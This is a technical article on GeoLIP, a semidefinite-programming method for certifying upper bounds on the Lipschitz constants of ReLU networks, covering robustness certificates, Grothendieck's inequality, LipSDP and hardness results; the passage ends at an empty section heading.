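# GeoLIP: Semidefinite Bounds on the Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks

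## What a Lipschitz bound certifies, and the quantity GeoLIP computes

GeoLIP is a method and open-source tool for computing guaranteed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of neural networks. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, so an upper bound on it limits how much a small change in the input can change the output. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) introduced the method at NeurIPS in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*. Given a trained network, GeoLIP returns an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each output score. It computes each bound by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. For networks with one hidden layer, Grothendieck's inequality limits how far the bound can exceed the quantity it approximates.

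Interest in such bounds comes from adversarial perturbations, which are changes an attacker makes to an input to cause a network to err. They are often too small for a person to notice. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of these perturbations to two groups. Biggio and colleagues framed evading a classifier as a minimization problem. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". They also offered a first explanation, based on the very large bounds they calculated for how much each layer of a network could amplify a disturbance.

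Many defences since then have looked robust against known attacks and then failed against better ones. A certificate is stronger because it is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the prediction, including perturbations nobody has tried.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

Let f be a function that takes an input with d coordinates and returns a single number. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which

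|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

The Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure the distance ‖x − x′‖. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any one coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The difference is large for images. Each image in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change every pixel by ε, in which case its Euclidean length is √784 ε = 28ε.

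The constant can be computed from gradients. A small perturbation δ changes the output by roughly the sum of ∂f/∂xᵢ · δᵢ over the coordinates. If an attacker may move each coordinate by at most ε, the best choice is to move every coordinate by the full ε, up where the partial derivative is positive and down where it is negative. The output then changes by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives, which is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. If the attacker instead has a Euclidean budget ε, the best choice is to move along the gradient, which changes the output by ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. The ℓ1 norm is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

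Adding up the small changes along the straight line between two inputs extends this to perturbations of any size. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest dual norm of the gradient over all inputs. Neural networks often have kinks where no gradient exists, but these points have zero volume, and the formula still holds when they are excluded.

If all 784 partial derivatives have size 0.1, the gradient has ℓ2 norm 2.8 and ℓ1 norm 78.4. Multiplying an ℓ2 bound by √d, here 28, always gives a valid ℓ∞ bound. Wang and colleagues say this bound is too loose to be useful in practice, so they built a program that handles the ℓ∞ case directly.

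The step from constant to certificate is short. A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest. Take the predicted class c and a rival j, and let g = f_c − f_j be the difference of their scores. At the input x this difference is the margin m, which is positive. If g has Lipschitz constant at most L, then for every perturbation δ

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖ = m − L‖δ‖,

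and the right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ < m/L. No perturbation smaller than m/L can reverse the order of the two classes. Doing this for each rival and keeping the smallest ratio gives a certified radius for the prediction as a whole.

A tool for single outputs can bound the difference of two scores directly, because that difference is the output of a network whose output weights are the difference of the two scores' output weights. The *GeoLIP* code repository instead lists a bound for each of the ten MNIST scores. Adding two of those bounds gives a valid but usually looser bound on the difference.

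A certified radius can also be computed from a single constant L for the whole vector of scores, with the same norm on inputs and outputs. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give this radius as m/(√2·L) for ℓ2 perturbations and m/(2L) for ℓ∞ perturbations, where m is now the gap to the runner-up. The extra factor of √2 or 2 covers the worst case, in which the top score falls while the runner-up rises. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) contains an example that attains this worst case, so removing the factor requires knowing more about the network. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, made early use of the relation between margin and Lipschitz constant to certify large networks and to train them for larger radii.

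The direction of an error in L matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that pixel values run from 0 to 1, the margin is 5 and the true constant is 250. The certified ℓ∞ radius is then 0.02, or about five grey levels in an 8-bit image. If the best available upper bound is 2,500, the radius shrinks to 0.002, or about half a grey level. The certificate is still true, but it is useless for an 8-bit image because any change to a pixel is at least one full level.

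Suppose instead that someone evaluates the gradient at many random inputs and uses the largest norm found, 100, as the Lipschitz constant. The claimed radius is then 0.05, but a successful attack may well exist between 0.02 and 0.05. Sampling never finds a value above the true constant, so any error makes the claimed radius too large. Wang and colleagues sample gradients at 200,000 random inputs per network only as a sanity check, since any valid upper bound must be at least as large as the sampled value. CLEVER, a more refined sampling method, fits a statistical distribution of extremes to the sampled gradient norms. It often gives close estimates, but Luo and colleagues still class it as providing no formal certificate.

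Even a sound certificate establishes only that the prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues stress that a model that is confidently wrong at x can be certified to stay wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

### Activation patterns and the formal global Lipschitz constant

The hidden units of the networks in question apply the ReLU function, σ(t) = max(t, 0). A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive, and its slope is then 1. When its input is negative the unit is off, with slope 0. A two-layer network, one with a single hidden layer of n units, has the form

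f(x) = u σ(Wx + b) + b′,

where W is the first weight matrix, u is the row of output weights, and b and b′ are constants known as biases. By the chain rule its gradient is

∇f(x) = Wᵀ D uᵀ,

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on at x and a 0 for each that is off. This record of on and off is the activation pattern. With k layers of weights the gradient becomes a longer product of the same type, W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ ⋯ Dₖ₋₁ uᵀ, with one on/off matrix for each hidden layer.

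Only the on/off matrices change with x, so the true Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of this product over the patterns that some input produces. Deciding which patterns occur is the hard part. Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 that even approximating the ℓ∞ constant of a ReLU network to within a constant factor is NP-hard.

GeoLIP, like most work on global bounds, aims at an easier target, the formal global Lipschitz constant or FGL. It is the maximum of the same norm over every combination of zeros and ones on the diagonals:

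FGL = max over all D₁, …, Dₖ₋₁ of ‖W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ ⋯ Dₖ₋₁ uᵀ‖,

with the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ perturbations and the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 perturbations. The true constant is a maximum over some of these patterns and the FGL a maximum over all of them, so the FGL can only be larger.

A second argument for this avoids the kinks. Between any two inputs, each ReLU unit's output changes by some fraction between 0 and 1 of the change in its input. Putting those fractions on the diagonals in place of zeros and ones gives the exact change in f, and the norm is largest when every fraction is 0 or 1.

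A computer can enumerate the 65,536 patterns of a 16-unit hidden layer in seconds, but a layer of 256 units has about 10⁷⁷ patterns, which is too many to enumerate.

How much does one lose by admitting impossible patterns? Take the function of one variable

f(x) = σ(x − 1) − σ(−x − 1).

The first unit is on only when x > 1 and the second only when x < −1, so they are never on together. The slope of f is 1 outside the interval from −1 to 1 and 0 inside it, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The formal gradient is y₁ + y₂, where each y is 1 if its unit is on and 0 if it is off. Its maximum is 2, which requires both units to be on, and no input produces that pattern.

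Changing only the biases gives σ(x + 1) − σ(−x + 1). Both units are on between −1 and 1, where the slope is 2, so the true constant equals the FGL. The biases determine which activation patterns can occur, but the formula for the FGL does not include the biases.

The gap between the FGL and the true Lipschitz constant can be arbitrarily large. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a network with one input and an even number n of hidden units, all with input weight 1 and with output weights alternating between −1 and 1. When all the biases are equal, the units cancel in pairs, so f is constant and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. When the biases alternate between 1 and −1, half of the units switch on before the others, and the true constant is n/2. The FGL is n/2 in both cases. Any valid bound computed from the weights alone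 must be at least n/2 for both networks. The example is contrived and doesn't show how large the gap is in networks that people use.

### Global and local constants

The Lipschitz constants discussed so far are global, meaning they hold for all pairs of inputs. A local Lipschitz constant covers only pairs inside a small region around one input, and it can be much smaller. In the first example above, both units are off everywhere within distance 1 of zero, so the local constant there is 0 while the global constant is 1. Fast-Lip, one of the methods that Luo and colleagues survey, uses this by sorting the ReLU units into those always on in the region, those always off and those that may switch. Only units in the last group can make the gradient vary within the region.

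However, a local bound supports a certificate only up to the edge of its region, and it requires a new computation for every input. A global bound needs only one computation per network, after which each certificate requires a single evaluation of the scores. Many local methods track the range of values each unit can take, and Kuang and colleagues point out that these ranges become uninformative once the region is large.

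GeoLIP computes only global bounds, for feed-forward networks with ReLU or another activation function of bounded slope. The attention layers in standard transformers, the architecture behind large language models, have no finite global Lipschitz constant because their sensitivity grows with the size of the input.

### The norm product bound

The fastest global bound to compute treats the layers one at a time, and it takes almost no time even for very deep networks. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the operator norms of its weight matrices. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the operator norm of a hidden layer is its largest row sum of absolute values, and the output row contributes its ℓ1 norm.

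The product usually overstates the constant because each factor describes its layer's worst case separately. The product is accurate only if the disturbance that the first matrix stretches most comes out, after the ReLU units have removed some of its coordinates, pointing in the direction that the second matrix stretches most, and so on through the network. Virmaux and Scaman made a rough estimate of the error for the ℓ2 case in 2018, which Luo and colleagues reproduce. If the directions of greatest stretch in neighbouring layers were independent and random, and the layers wide, the product would overstate the constant by a factor of about π at each junction between layers. With eight layers of weights, that is π⁷, or roughly 3,000. Trained layers are not independent, so the figure only indicates how the error compounds with depth.

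The norm product also does not account for cancellation within a layer. In the network with alternating output weights, it is n, twice the FGL, because it adds the magnitudes of positive and negative contributions that cannot reinforce each other under any activation pattern.

The norm product also depends on how the network is written down. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of one hidden unit by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the function and the FGL unchanged, but the norm product can grow, and it grows without limit as the multiplier increases.

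Kuang and colleagues measured how much this matters on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The ℓ2 norm product was 26.78. Searching for the best rescaling reduced it to 21.94, and a semidefinite method reached 17.88, so rescaling alone closed more than half of the gap between the norm product and the semidefinite bound. They cite published cases where the product is loose by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. They also argue that the product becomes much tighter when training penalizes it, so the looseness depends largely on how the network was trained. GeoLIP, however, is meant to bound networks that have already been trained.

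### Semidefinite programs

A semidefinite program is a compromise between the norm product, which is fast to compute but loose, and the enumeration of all patterns, which is exact but infeasible. Like a linear program, it maximizes a linear function under linear constraints, but its unknowns are the entries of a symmetric matrix X that must also have no negative eigenvalues. Equivalently, there are vectors v₁, v₂, … such that each entry Xᵢⱼ is the inner product of vᵢ and vⱼ. For example, if X is a 2 × 2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and an unknown number t in the two other places, the condition holds exactly when −1 ≤ t ≤ 1. If v₁ and v₂ had to be signs, +1 or −1, their product t could only be −1 or 1. The program also allows every value in between, which replaces a search through separate combinations with a search over a convex set, where standard algorithms find the maximum to any desired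 accuracy in polynomial time. Enlarging the search in this way is called a relaxation. Because all the original combinations remain available, the maximum cannot fall, so a relaxation of the FGL always gives a valid upper bound on it.

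## Two-layer networks: the semidefinite program and Grothendieck's inequality

In a network with one hidden layer, the FGL is a maximum over the on/off choices of that layer alone. It closely resembles a matrix problem that mathematicians have studied since the 1950s. Wang and colleagues use this connection to build GeoLIP's program for such networks, called the natural relaxation, and to prove a limit on how far its answer can lie above the FGL.

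### From activation patterns to signs

In the gradient Wᵀ D uᵀ of a two-layer network, let y be the activation pattern on the diagonal of D. The product D uᵀ multiplies each output weight by the matching entry of y, so it equals diag(u) y, where diag(u) is the diagonal matrix of output weights. Setting

A = Wᵀ diag(u)

therefore turns the gradient into Ay. (The published paper has a misprint at this step, with a second y where u belongs.) Each column of A belongs to one hidden unit and contains that unit's input weights times its output weight. The product Ay adds up the columns of the units that are on, and the ℓ∞ FGL is

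FGL = max over y in {0,1}ⁿ of ‖Ay‖₁.

In the classical problem, the ∞→1 norm of a matrix M, written ‖M‖∞→1, is the largest value of ‖Mt‖₁ over all vectors t with entries +1 or −1. The problem here instead uses vectors y with entries 0 or 1. Substituting y = (t + e)/2, where e is the all-ones vector, gives Ay = ½(At + Ae), which has nearly the classical form but includes the fixed term Ae.

Wang and colleagues deal with that term by multiplying it by one extra sign t₀. Allowing t₀ = −1 can't raise the maximum, because flipping t₀ and all the other signs together only reverses the vector At + t₀Ae and leaves its ℓ1 norm unchanged. Hence

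FGL = ½ ‖[A, Ae]‖∞→1,

where [A, Ae] is the matrix A with one more column, the sum of the others.

The same step works for any activation function whose slope stays within fixed limits. For the sigmoid, whose slope lies between 0 and ¼, the result is a quarter of the ReLU value for the same weights.

### From signs to unit vectors

The ℓ1 norm is itself a maximum over signs, since ‖z‖₁ is the largest value of Σ sᵢzᵢ when each sᵢ is +1 or −1. With B = [A, Ae], the FGL becomes

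FGL = ½ max Σᵢ Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sᵢ tⱼ over all signs sᵢ and tⱼ.

Here sᵢ is the direction in which the attacker moves input i, and tⱼ records whether hidden unit j is on or off, apart from the last t, which is the extra sign. The natural relaxation replaces every sign by a unit vector and every product of signs by an inner product:

GeoLIP bound = ½ max Σᵢ Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ ⟨pᵢ, qⱼ⟩ over all unit vectors pᵢ and qⱼ.

The inner products are entries of a symmetric matrix X with no negative eigenvalues and with ones on its diagonal, so this is a semidefinite program. X has one row per input, one per hidden unit and one for the extra sign, so an MNIST network with 256 hidden units gives 784 + 256 + 1 = 1,041 rows. Signs are unit vectors in one dimension, so the program's maximum is at least the FGL.

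How much larger can it be? In the 1950s Alexander Grothendieck proved, in work on functional analysis, that there is a number K such that every real matrix B of every size satisfies

max Σᵢ Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ ⟨pᵢ, qⱼ⟩ ≤ K ‖B‖∞→1.

The smallest such number is the Grothendieck constant K_G, which is a little below 1.78. Applying the inequality to B = [A, Ae] and halving both sides gives

FGL ≤ GeoLIP bound ≤ K_G · FGL.

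So K_G is an approximation ratio for GeoLIP on two-layer networks, and it does not grow with the number of inputs or hidden units. If GeoLIP returns 100, the FGL lies between about 56 and 100.

It isn't obvious that any such constant exists, since the vectors may spread over a thousand dimensions. The standard argument is to convert the vectors back into signs and measure how much of the program's value is lost. A random hyperplane through the origin gives each vector the sign +1 or −1, depending on which side it lies. The hyperplane separates two unit vectors p and q at an angle θ with probability θ/π, so the average product of their signs is (2/π) arcsin⟨p, q⟩. If this were a fixed multiple of ⟨p, q⟩, the random signs would on average achieve that multiple of the program's value.

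Because the arcsine is not linear, Krivine's method from the 1970s adjusts the vectors before cutting. It replaces them with new unit vectors whose inner products are sin(c⟨pᵢ, qⱼ⟩), which is possible for c = ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.881. The arcsine then undoes the sine, and the average product of signs is exactly (2c/π)⟨pᵢ, qⱼ⟩, or about 0.561 times the original inner product. Summed over the matrix, the random signs give on average 0.561 times the program's value, so at least one choice of signs does as well as that. The program's value is therefore at most 1/0.561, or about 1.782, times the value of the best choice of signs. Saha, Li and colleagues (2026) start from this method in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*.

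### A worked example with two inputs

Take W with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and u = (1, 1). Without biases the network is

f(x) = σ(x₁ + x₂) + σ(x₁ − x₂).

The matrix A has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The gradient is (1, 1) with only the first unit on, (1, −1) with only the second on, and (2, 0) with both on. All three have ℓ1 norm 2, so the FGL is 2. Every activation pattern occurs at some input, so the true Lipschitz constant is also 2.

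For the program, add the column Ae to get

B = [ 1  1  2 ]
    [ 1 −1  0 ].

Once p₁ and p₂ are fixed, the best choice for each qⱼ is to point along the combination of p₁ and p₂ that column j prescribes, and it then contributes the length of that combination. The bound is therefore

½ max ( ‖p₁ + p₂‖ + ‖p₁ − p₂‖ + ‖2p₁‖ ).

If p₁ and p₂ are signs, they are either equal or opposite, so one of the first two lengths is 2, the other is 0, and the total is 4. The FGL is half of that, or 2. Unit vectors can also be perpendicular, in which case both lengths are √2 and the total is 2√2 + 2. No other angle gives a larger total, because the squares of the two lengths always add up to 4. GeoLIP's bound is half of this total, 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414, which is 21% above the FGL.

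The norm product is 4, the largest row sum of W (2) times the ℓ1 norm of u (also 2). For a given margin, GeoLIP's bound certifies 83% of the radius that the exact constant would, and the norm product certifies 50%.

### Euclidean perturbations and other norms

For ℓ2 perturbations the quantity to maximize is ‖Ay‖₂. Its square is ¼‖Bt‖₂², with the same matrix B and the same signs t as before, and this expands into a sum over pairs of hidden units. The attacker's signs sᵢ drop out. Replacing the remaining signs by unit vectors gives

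ℓ2 bound = ½ √( max Σⱼ Σₖ (BᵀB)ⱼₖ ⟨qⱼ, qₖ⟩ ).

The unknown matrix now has only n + 1 rows for n hidden units, 257 in the MNIST example, however many inputs there are.

The guarantee is also better because BᵀB has no negative eigenvalues. For such matrices, the little Grothendieck inequality shows that the maximum over unit vectors is at most π/2 times the maximum over signs. The proof needs only the random hyperplane, without Krivine's adjustment, because the curvature of the arcsine can only raise the average for these matrices. The Lipschitz bound takes the square root of the maximum over unit vectors, so its approximation ratio is √(π/2) ≈ 1.253.

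In the worked example, the largest Euclidean gradient norm is 2, which occurs when both units are on. The semidefinite program reaches its maximum of 16 when all three vectors coincide, which gives ½√16 = 2. The norm product is also √2 · √2 = 2, so all three methods agree in ℓ2. Multiplying this value by √d = √2 converts it into an ℓ∞ bound of 2.83. Although the ℓ2 value is exact, this bound is looser than the 2.414 from the program for ℓ∞. LipSDP, an earlier method for ℓ2 bounds, computes the same ℓ2 bound as GeoLIP on two-layer networks using a different derivation.

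A constant approximation ratio is available for every ℓp norm with p from 2 to ∞. For all p below 2, Wang and colleagues cite Bhattiprolu and colleagues (2018), who showed that the corresponding matrix norms are hard to approximate even within factors that grow almost like a power of the matrix size. But p = 1 is an exception. The dual norm is then the largest absolute entry of Ay, and one can maximize it exactly by summing the positive and negative entries of each row of A separately and taking the largest absolute sum.

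### The same program in 2018

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang derived an equivalent of GeoLIP's ℓ∞ program four years earlier, in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018). They bounded the difference between two class scores, wrote the gradient norm as a maximum over the units' slopes and attack directions, and noticed that this maximization resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. They then followed the pattern of Goemans and Williamson's 1995 semidefinite relaxation of MAXCUT.

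For the same weights, the two programs give the same value, although they are written slightly differently. The 2018 matrix contains every weight twice, once on each side of the diagonal, so its factor is ¼ where GeoLIP's is ½. The 2018 program also allows vectors shorter than 1, but this doesn't affect the value, because lengthening a short vector in a direction perpendicular to all the others doesn't change its inner products with them.

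For ℓ∞, GeoLIP added a proven limit on the ratio between the relaxation's value and the FGL. Raghunathan and colleagues had proved that their value is a valid upper bound, which is all a certificate needs, but they gave no limit on how far it could exceed the FGL. Wang and colleagues describe this earlier use of the relaxation as a heuristic, which is fair with regard to its tightness but not its soundness. The ratio doesn't make any certificate larger, but it shows how much could be gained from a better method of bounding the FGL.

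### Whether the ratio can be improved

Wang and colleagues prove that computing the ℓ∞ FGL is MAXSNP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can bring the ratio arbitrarily close to 1 unless P = NP. Their proof starts from the cut norm of a matrix, which is the largest absolute sum of entries one can get by selecting some rows and some columns, and which was already known to be hard to compute. For any matrix, they construct a two-layer network whose FGL is exactly twice the matrix's cut norm. The result leaves open where between 1 and K_G the best ratio achievable in polynomial time lies.

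A construction settles this by making the FGL equal to the ∞→1 norm. If every hidden unit in a two-layer network is given a duplicate with the opposite output weight, A becomes [A, −A]. Each pair of units then contributes its column of A with a factor of +1, −1 or, if both or neither are on, 0. Because the norm is convex, factors of +1 and −1 are enough to reach the maximum. The FGL of the doubled network is therefore exactly ‖A‖∞→1. Since every matrix is the A of some network, any algorithm that approximates the FGL within a given ratio also approximates the ∞→1 norm within that ratio.

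In the doubled network the extra column Ae is zero, so the program returns exactly the unit-vector maximum for A. Doubling the worked example leaves the FGL at 2 but raises GeoLIP's bound to 2√2 ≈ 2.83, so the ratio of the bound to the FGL rises from 1.21 to 1.41. Some matrices have ratios arbitrarily close to K_G, and each gives a two-layer network on which GeoLIP's bound has the same ratio. Therefore no analysis of this program can prove a guarantee better than K_G.

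Raghavendra and Steurer showed in 2009 that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, approximating the ∞→1 norm within any factor below K_G is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless P = NP. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. In a unique game, each variable takes a value from a fixed finite list, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that, for a long enough list, it is NP-hard to tell games in which almost all constraints can be satisfied at once from games in which almost none can. Its best-known consequence, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, is that for many optimization problems it is NP-hard to get even a slightly better approximation than semidefinite relaxation gives.

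OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, found by one of its AI models, on October 6, 2026. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results released that day, the proof converts instances of 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about logical formulas, into unique games. It also has a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Raghavendra and Steurer's theorem therefore no longer has to assume the conjecture. Through the doubled network, the theorem implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio below K_G for the ℓ∞ FGL unless P = NP.

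The hardness result for the ℓ2 case does not depend on the conjecture. Briët, Regev and Saket had already proved that it is NP-hard to approximate the corresponding norm within a factor smaller than √(π/2), and the doubling argument applies there unchanged. Both hardness results concern the worst case over all networks. Other methods could still do better on the networks people train, and GeoLIP's own error on those networks may be far below the guaranteed bound.

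Oddly, nobody knows the exact value of the ratio that is now proved optimal. Wang and colleagues could cite only K_G < 1.783. Krivine had conjectured that his own bound, 1.7822, was the true value, until Braverman and three colleagues showed in 2011 that K_G is strictly smaller, without giving a figure for the difference. From below, the record stood at about 1.677 for decades. In August 2026 Saha and colleagues narrowed the range to between 1.7135 and 1.7819. Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, followed in October with

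1.773 ≤ K_G ≤ 1.7799,

and their numerical search suggests a value near 1.779. Both groups worked with AI systems, and the October proof rests on thousands of numerical inequalities that would have been impossible to obtain by hand. For GeoLIP the improvement from above is negligible. The lower bound is more informative, because it means that the worst-case ratio of any efficient method is at least 1.773 unless P = NP.

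### Why the true constant is harder

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves a much stronger hardness result. It does not contradict the results above, because it is about the true Lipschitz constant and its proof uses networks with two hidden layers. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3SAT takes exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network within a factor of N^(1−c), where N is the size of the network's description and c is any positive number. This factor can grow almost in proportion to N, which makes it far worse than 1.78.

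The proof encodes a graph in a network. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them, and finding the largest one is among the hardest problems to approximate. The network has one input per vertex, and its first hidden layer clips each input to between −1 and 1. The second hidden layer has one unit per vertex, which is on only if that vertex's input is close to 1 and all its neighbours' inputs are close to −1, so units for neighbouring vertices are never on together. Jordan and Dimakis scale the weights so that the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient equals the size of the largest independent set.

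The difficulty comes entirely from determining which activation patterns can occur, and the FGL ignores this. If a graph has 100 vertices with an edge between every pair, its largest independent set has one vertex, so the true constant of the network is 1. The FGL allows all 100 units in the second hidden layer to be on at once, and it equals 98. Even the exact value of the FGL would therefore reveal almost nothing about the size of the largest independent set. The factor K_G limits only how far GeoLIP can be from the FGL, and the FGL can be arbitrarily far above the true constant.

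*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a two-layer network is NP-hard for every ℓp norm, including ℓ∞. Its hardness results for approximation apply only to networks with at least three layers of weights, the number used in Jordan and Dimakis's construction.

Froese and colleagues also examine whether the problem is easier with few inputs. The hidden units of a two-layer network divide the input space into regions, and the gradient is constant within each, so checking every region gives the true constant. With two inputs, 256 hidden units produce at most 32,897 regions, which a computer can check quickly. But the number of regions grows roughly like n^d for n units and d inputs, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis no algorithm can do substantially better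 than this enumeration. Enumeration is infeasible for the 784 inputs of an MNIST image.

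## Deeper networks: the dual program, LipSDP and the cost of solving

The natural relaxation works because the FGL of a two-layer network is a maximum over products of two signs, one for an input and one for a hidden unit. A second hidden layer adds a third factor. If V is the matrix of weights between the two hidden layers, and y and y′ are their activation patterns, the ℓ∞ FGL is

max Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ (uₖ Vₖⱼ Wⱼᵢ) sᵢ yⱼ y′ₖ,

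where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 and each y and y′ is 0 or 1. Every further layer adds another factor. The unknowns of a semidefinite program are inner products of pairs of vectors, so its matrix has no entry for a product of three. Wang and colleagues point out that this is a special case of computing the cut norm of a tensor, an array with three indices instead of two. Whether any efficient algorithm approximates that norm within a constant factor was an open problem when they wrote. The tensors that come from networks have extra structure, but they had no technique for using it in a proof.

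GeoLIP avoids the problem by giving the change in each hidden unit its own variable. The changes in each layer then depend only on those in the previous layer, and the constraints involve products of at most two variables, however deep the network is.

### Building the dual program

Start with a two-layer network and two inputs that differ by Δx. The input to hidden unit i changes by wᵢΔx, where wᵢ is row i of W, and its output changes by some amount Δzᵢ. The network's output changes by uΔz. The biases cancel in all these differences, so b can stand for something else here: let a and b be the smallest and largest slopes of the activation function, which are 0 and 1 for ReLU. Then Δzᵢ lies between a·wᵢΔx and b·wᵢΔx, which is the same as

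(Δzᵢ − a wᵢΔx)(b wᵢΔx − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0.

For ReLU this becomes Δzᵢ(wᵢΔx − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size at most 1 also satisfies Δxⱼ² ≤ 1 for each input. The largest uΔz under all these constraints is exactly the FGL, so the problem is still as hard as before.

The next step is to give each unit's inequality a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and each input's inequality a multiplier τⱼ ≥ 0, and to look for a number ζ such that

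2uΔz − ζ + Σⱼ τⱼ(1 − Δxⱼ²) + 2 Σᵢ λᵢ(Δzᵢ − a wᵢΔx)(b wᵢΔx − Δzᵢ) ≤ 0

for all real Δx and Δz, including those that break the constraints. When the constraints do hold, both sums are at least zero, so 2uΔz can be at most ζ. The output therefore changes by at most ζ/2, which makes ζ/2 an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

The left-hand side is a quadratic expression in Δx and Δz. It is never positive exactly when the following symmetric matrix has no positive eigenvalues, that is, when it is negative semidefinite:

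    [ Στⱼ − ζ     0                   u         ]
    [ 0           −2ab WᵀΛW − T       (a+b)WᵀΛ  ]
    [ uᵀ          (a+b)ΛW             −2Λ       ]

Here Λ and T are the diagonal matrices of the λᵢ and the τⱼ. (The published paper has WᵀWΛ in the middle block, a misprint that makes no difference for ReLU because ab = 0.) All the unknowns enter linearly, so finding the smallest ζ is a semidefinite program. Any multipliers that satisfy the matrix condition give a valid bound, even if they are far from optimal, and most of the faster methods below rely on this.

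A single ReLU unit, f(x) = uσ(wx), is small enough to check by hand. Its Lipschitz constant is |uw|, the slope when the unit is on. Take u and w positive and choose τ = uw, λ = u/w and ζ = 2uw. The expression above then simplifies to

−(u/w) [ (w − Δz)² + (wΔx − Δz)² ],

which is never positive, so ζ/2 = uw is a valid bound. No smaller bound is possible, because a change of Δx = 1 with the unit on does change the output by uw. With absolute values in the multipliers the same holds for negative weights, and the program returns exactly |uw|.

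For a deeper network, each hidden layer has its own vector of changes, and each unit has one inequality that relates its change to those of the previous layer. The matrix gains one row for each added unit. Each layer's block is linked only to those of adjacent layers, and the output weights u link the last hidden layer to the corner of the matrix. For 784 inputs and seven hidden layers of 64 units, the matrix has 1 + 784 + 448 = 1,233 rows. Wang and colleagues note that the same method extends to networks with skip connections, in which a layer's output also goes directly to a later layer.

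### The same network block in LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) had already used these slope inequalities to build LipSDP in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. LipSDP's matrix looks different from GeoLIP's because it bounds the square of the ℓ2 constant and has no row for the constant 1. Wang and colleagues multiplied it out and found that the part describing the network is identical to GeoLIP's at every depth.

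LipSDP differs from GeoLIP in the perturbation it allows. An ℓ2 perturbation of size at most 1 satisfies a single inequality, ΣΔxⱼ² ≤ 1, so one multiplier γ replaces all the τⱼ. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) write LipSDP in this form in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*. The corner entry is γ − ζ, where GeoLIP has Στⱼ − ζ, and the diagonal entry for every input is −γ.

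By treating ℓ∞ directly, GeoLIP can improve on the crude conversion that multiplies LipSDP's ℓ2 bound by √d. If all the τⱼ in GeoLIP's program are forced to be equal, the smallest possible ζ/2 is exactly this converted bound. Giving each input its own multiplier can lower this value but never raise it.

For two-layer networks, LipSDP is the dual of GeoLIP's ℓ2 program, and the two bounds coincide. To see why, turn the numbers in the constrained problem into vectors, as in the natural relaxation. Each Δxⱼ becomes a vector pⱼ, each Δzᵢ a vector rᵢ, and the constant 1 a unit vector q₀. The input change wᵢΔx becomes hᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼpⱼ. For ReLU, the slope inequality now reads ⟨rᵢ, hᵢ − rᵢ⟩ ≥ 0, which confines rᵢ to the ball that has the segment from 0 to hᵢ as a diameter. The most that unit i can add to the output on this ball is

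½ ( ⟨uᵢhᵢ, q₀⟩ + ‖uᵢhᵢ‖ ).

This is also what the unit contributes to the natural relaxation when its own unit vector points in the best direction. The argument never uses the constraint on the pⱼ, so it covers both norms. The constraint ‖pⱼ‖ ≤ 1 for each input gives GeoLIP's two ℓ∞ programs, and Σ‖pⱼ‖² ≤ 1 gives LipSDP and GeoLIP's ℓ2 program. Standard duality theory guarantees that the best multipliers reach the same value as the best vectors. In Wang and colleagues' tests on five two-layer networks, the two programs in each pair agreed to every reported digit.

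### An invalid variant, and the missing guarantee

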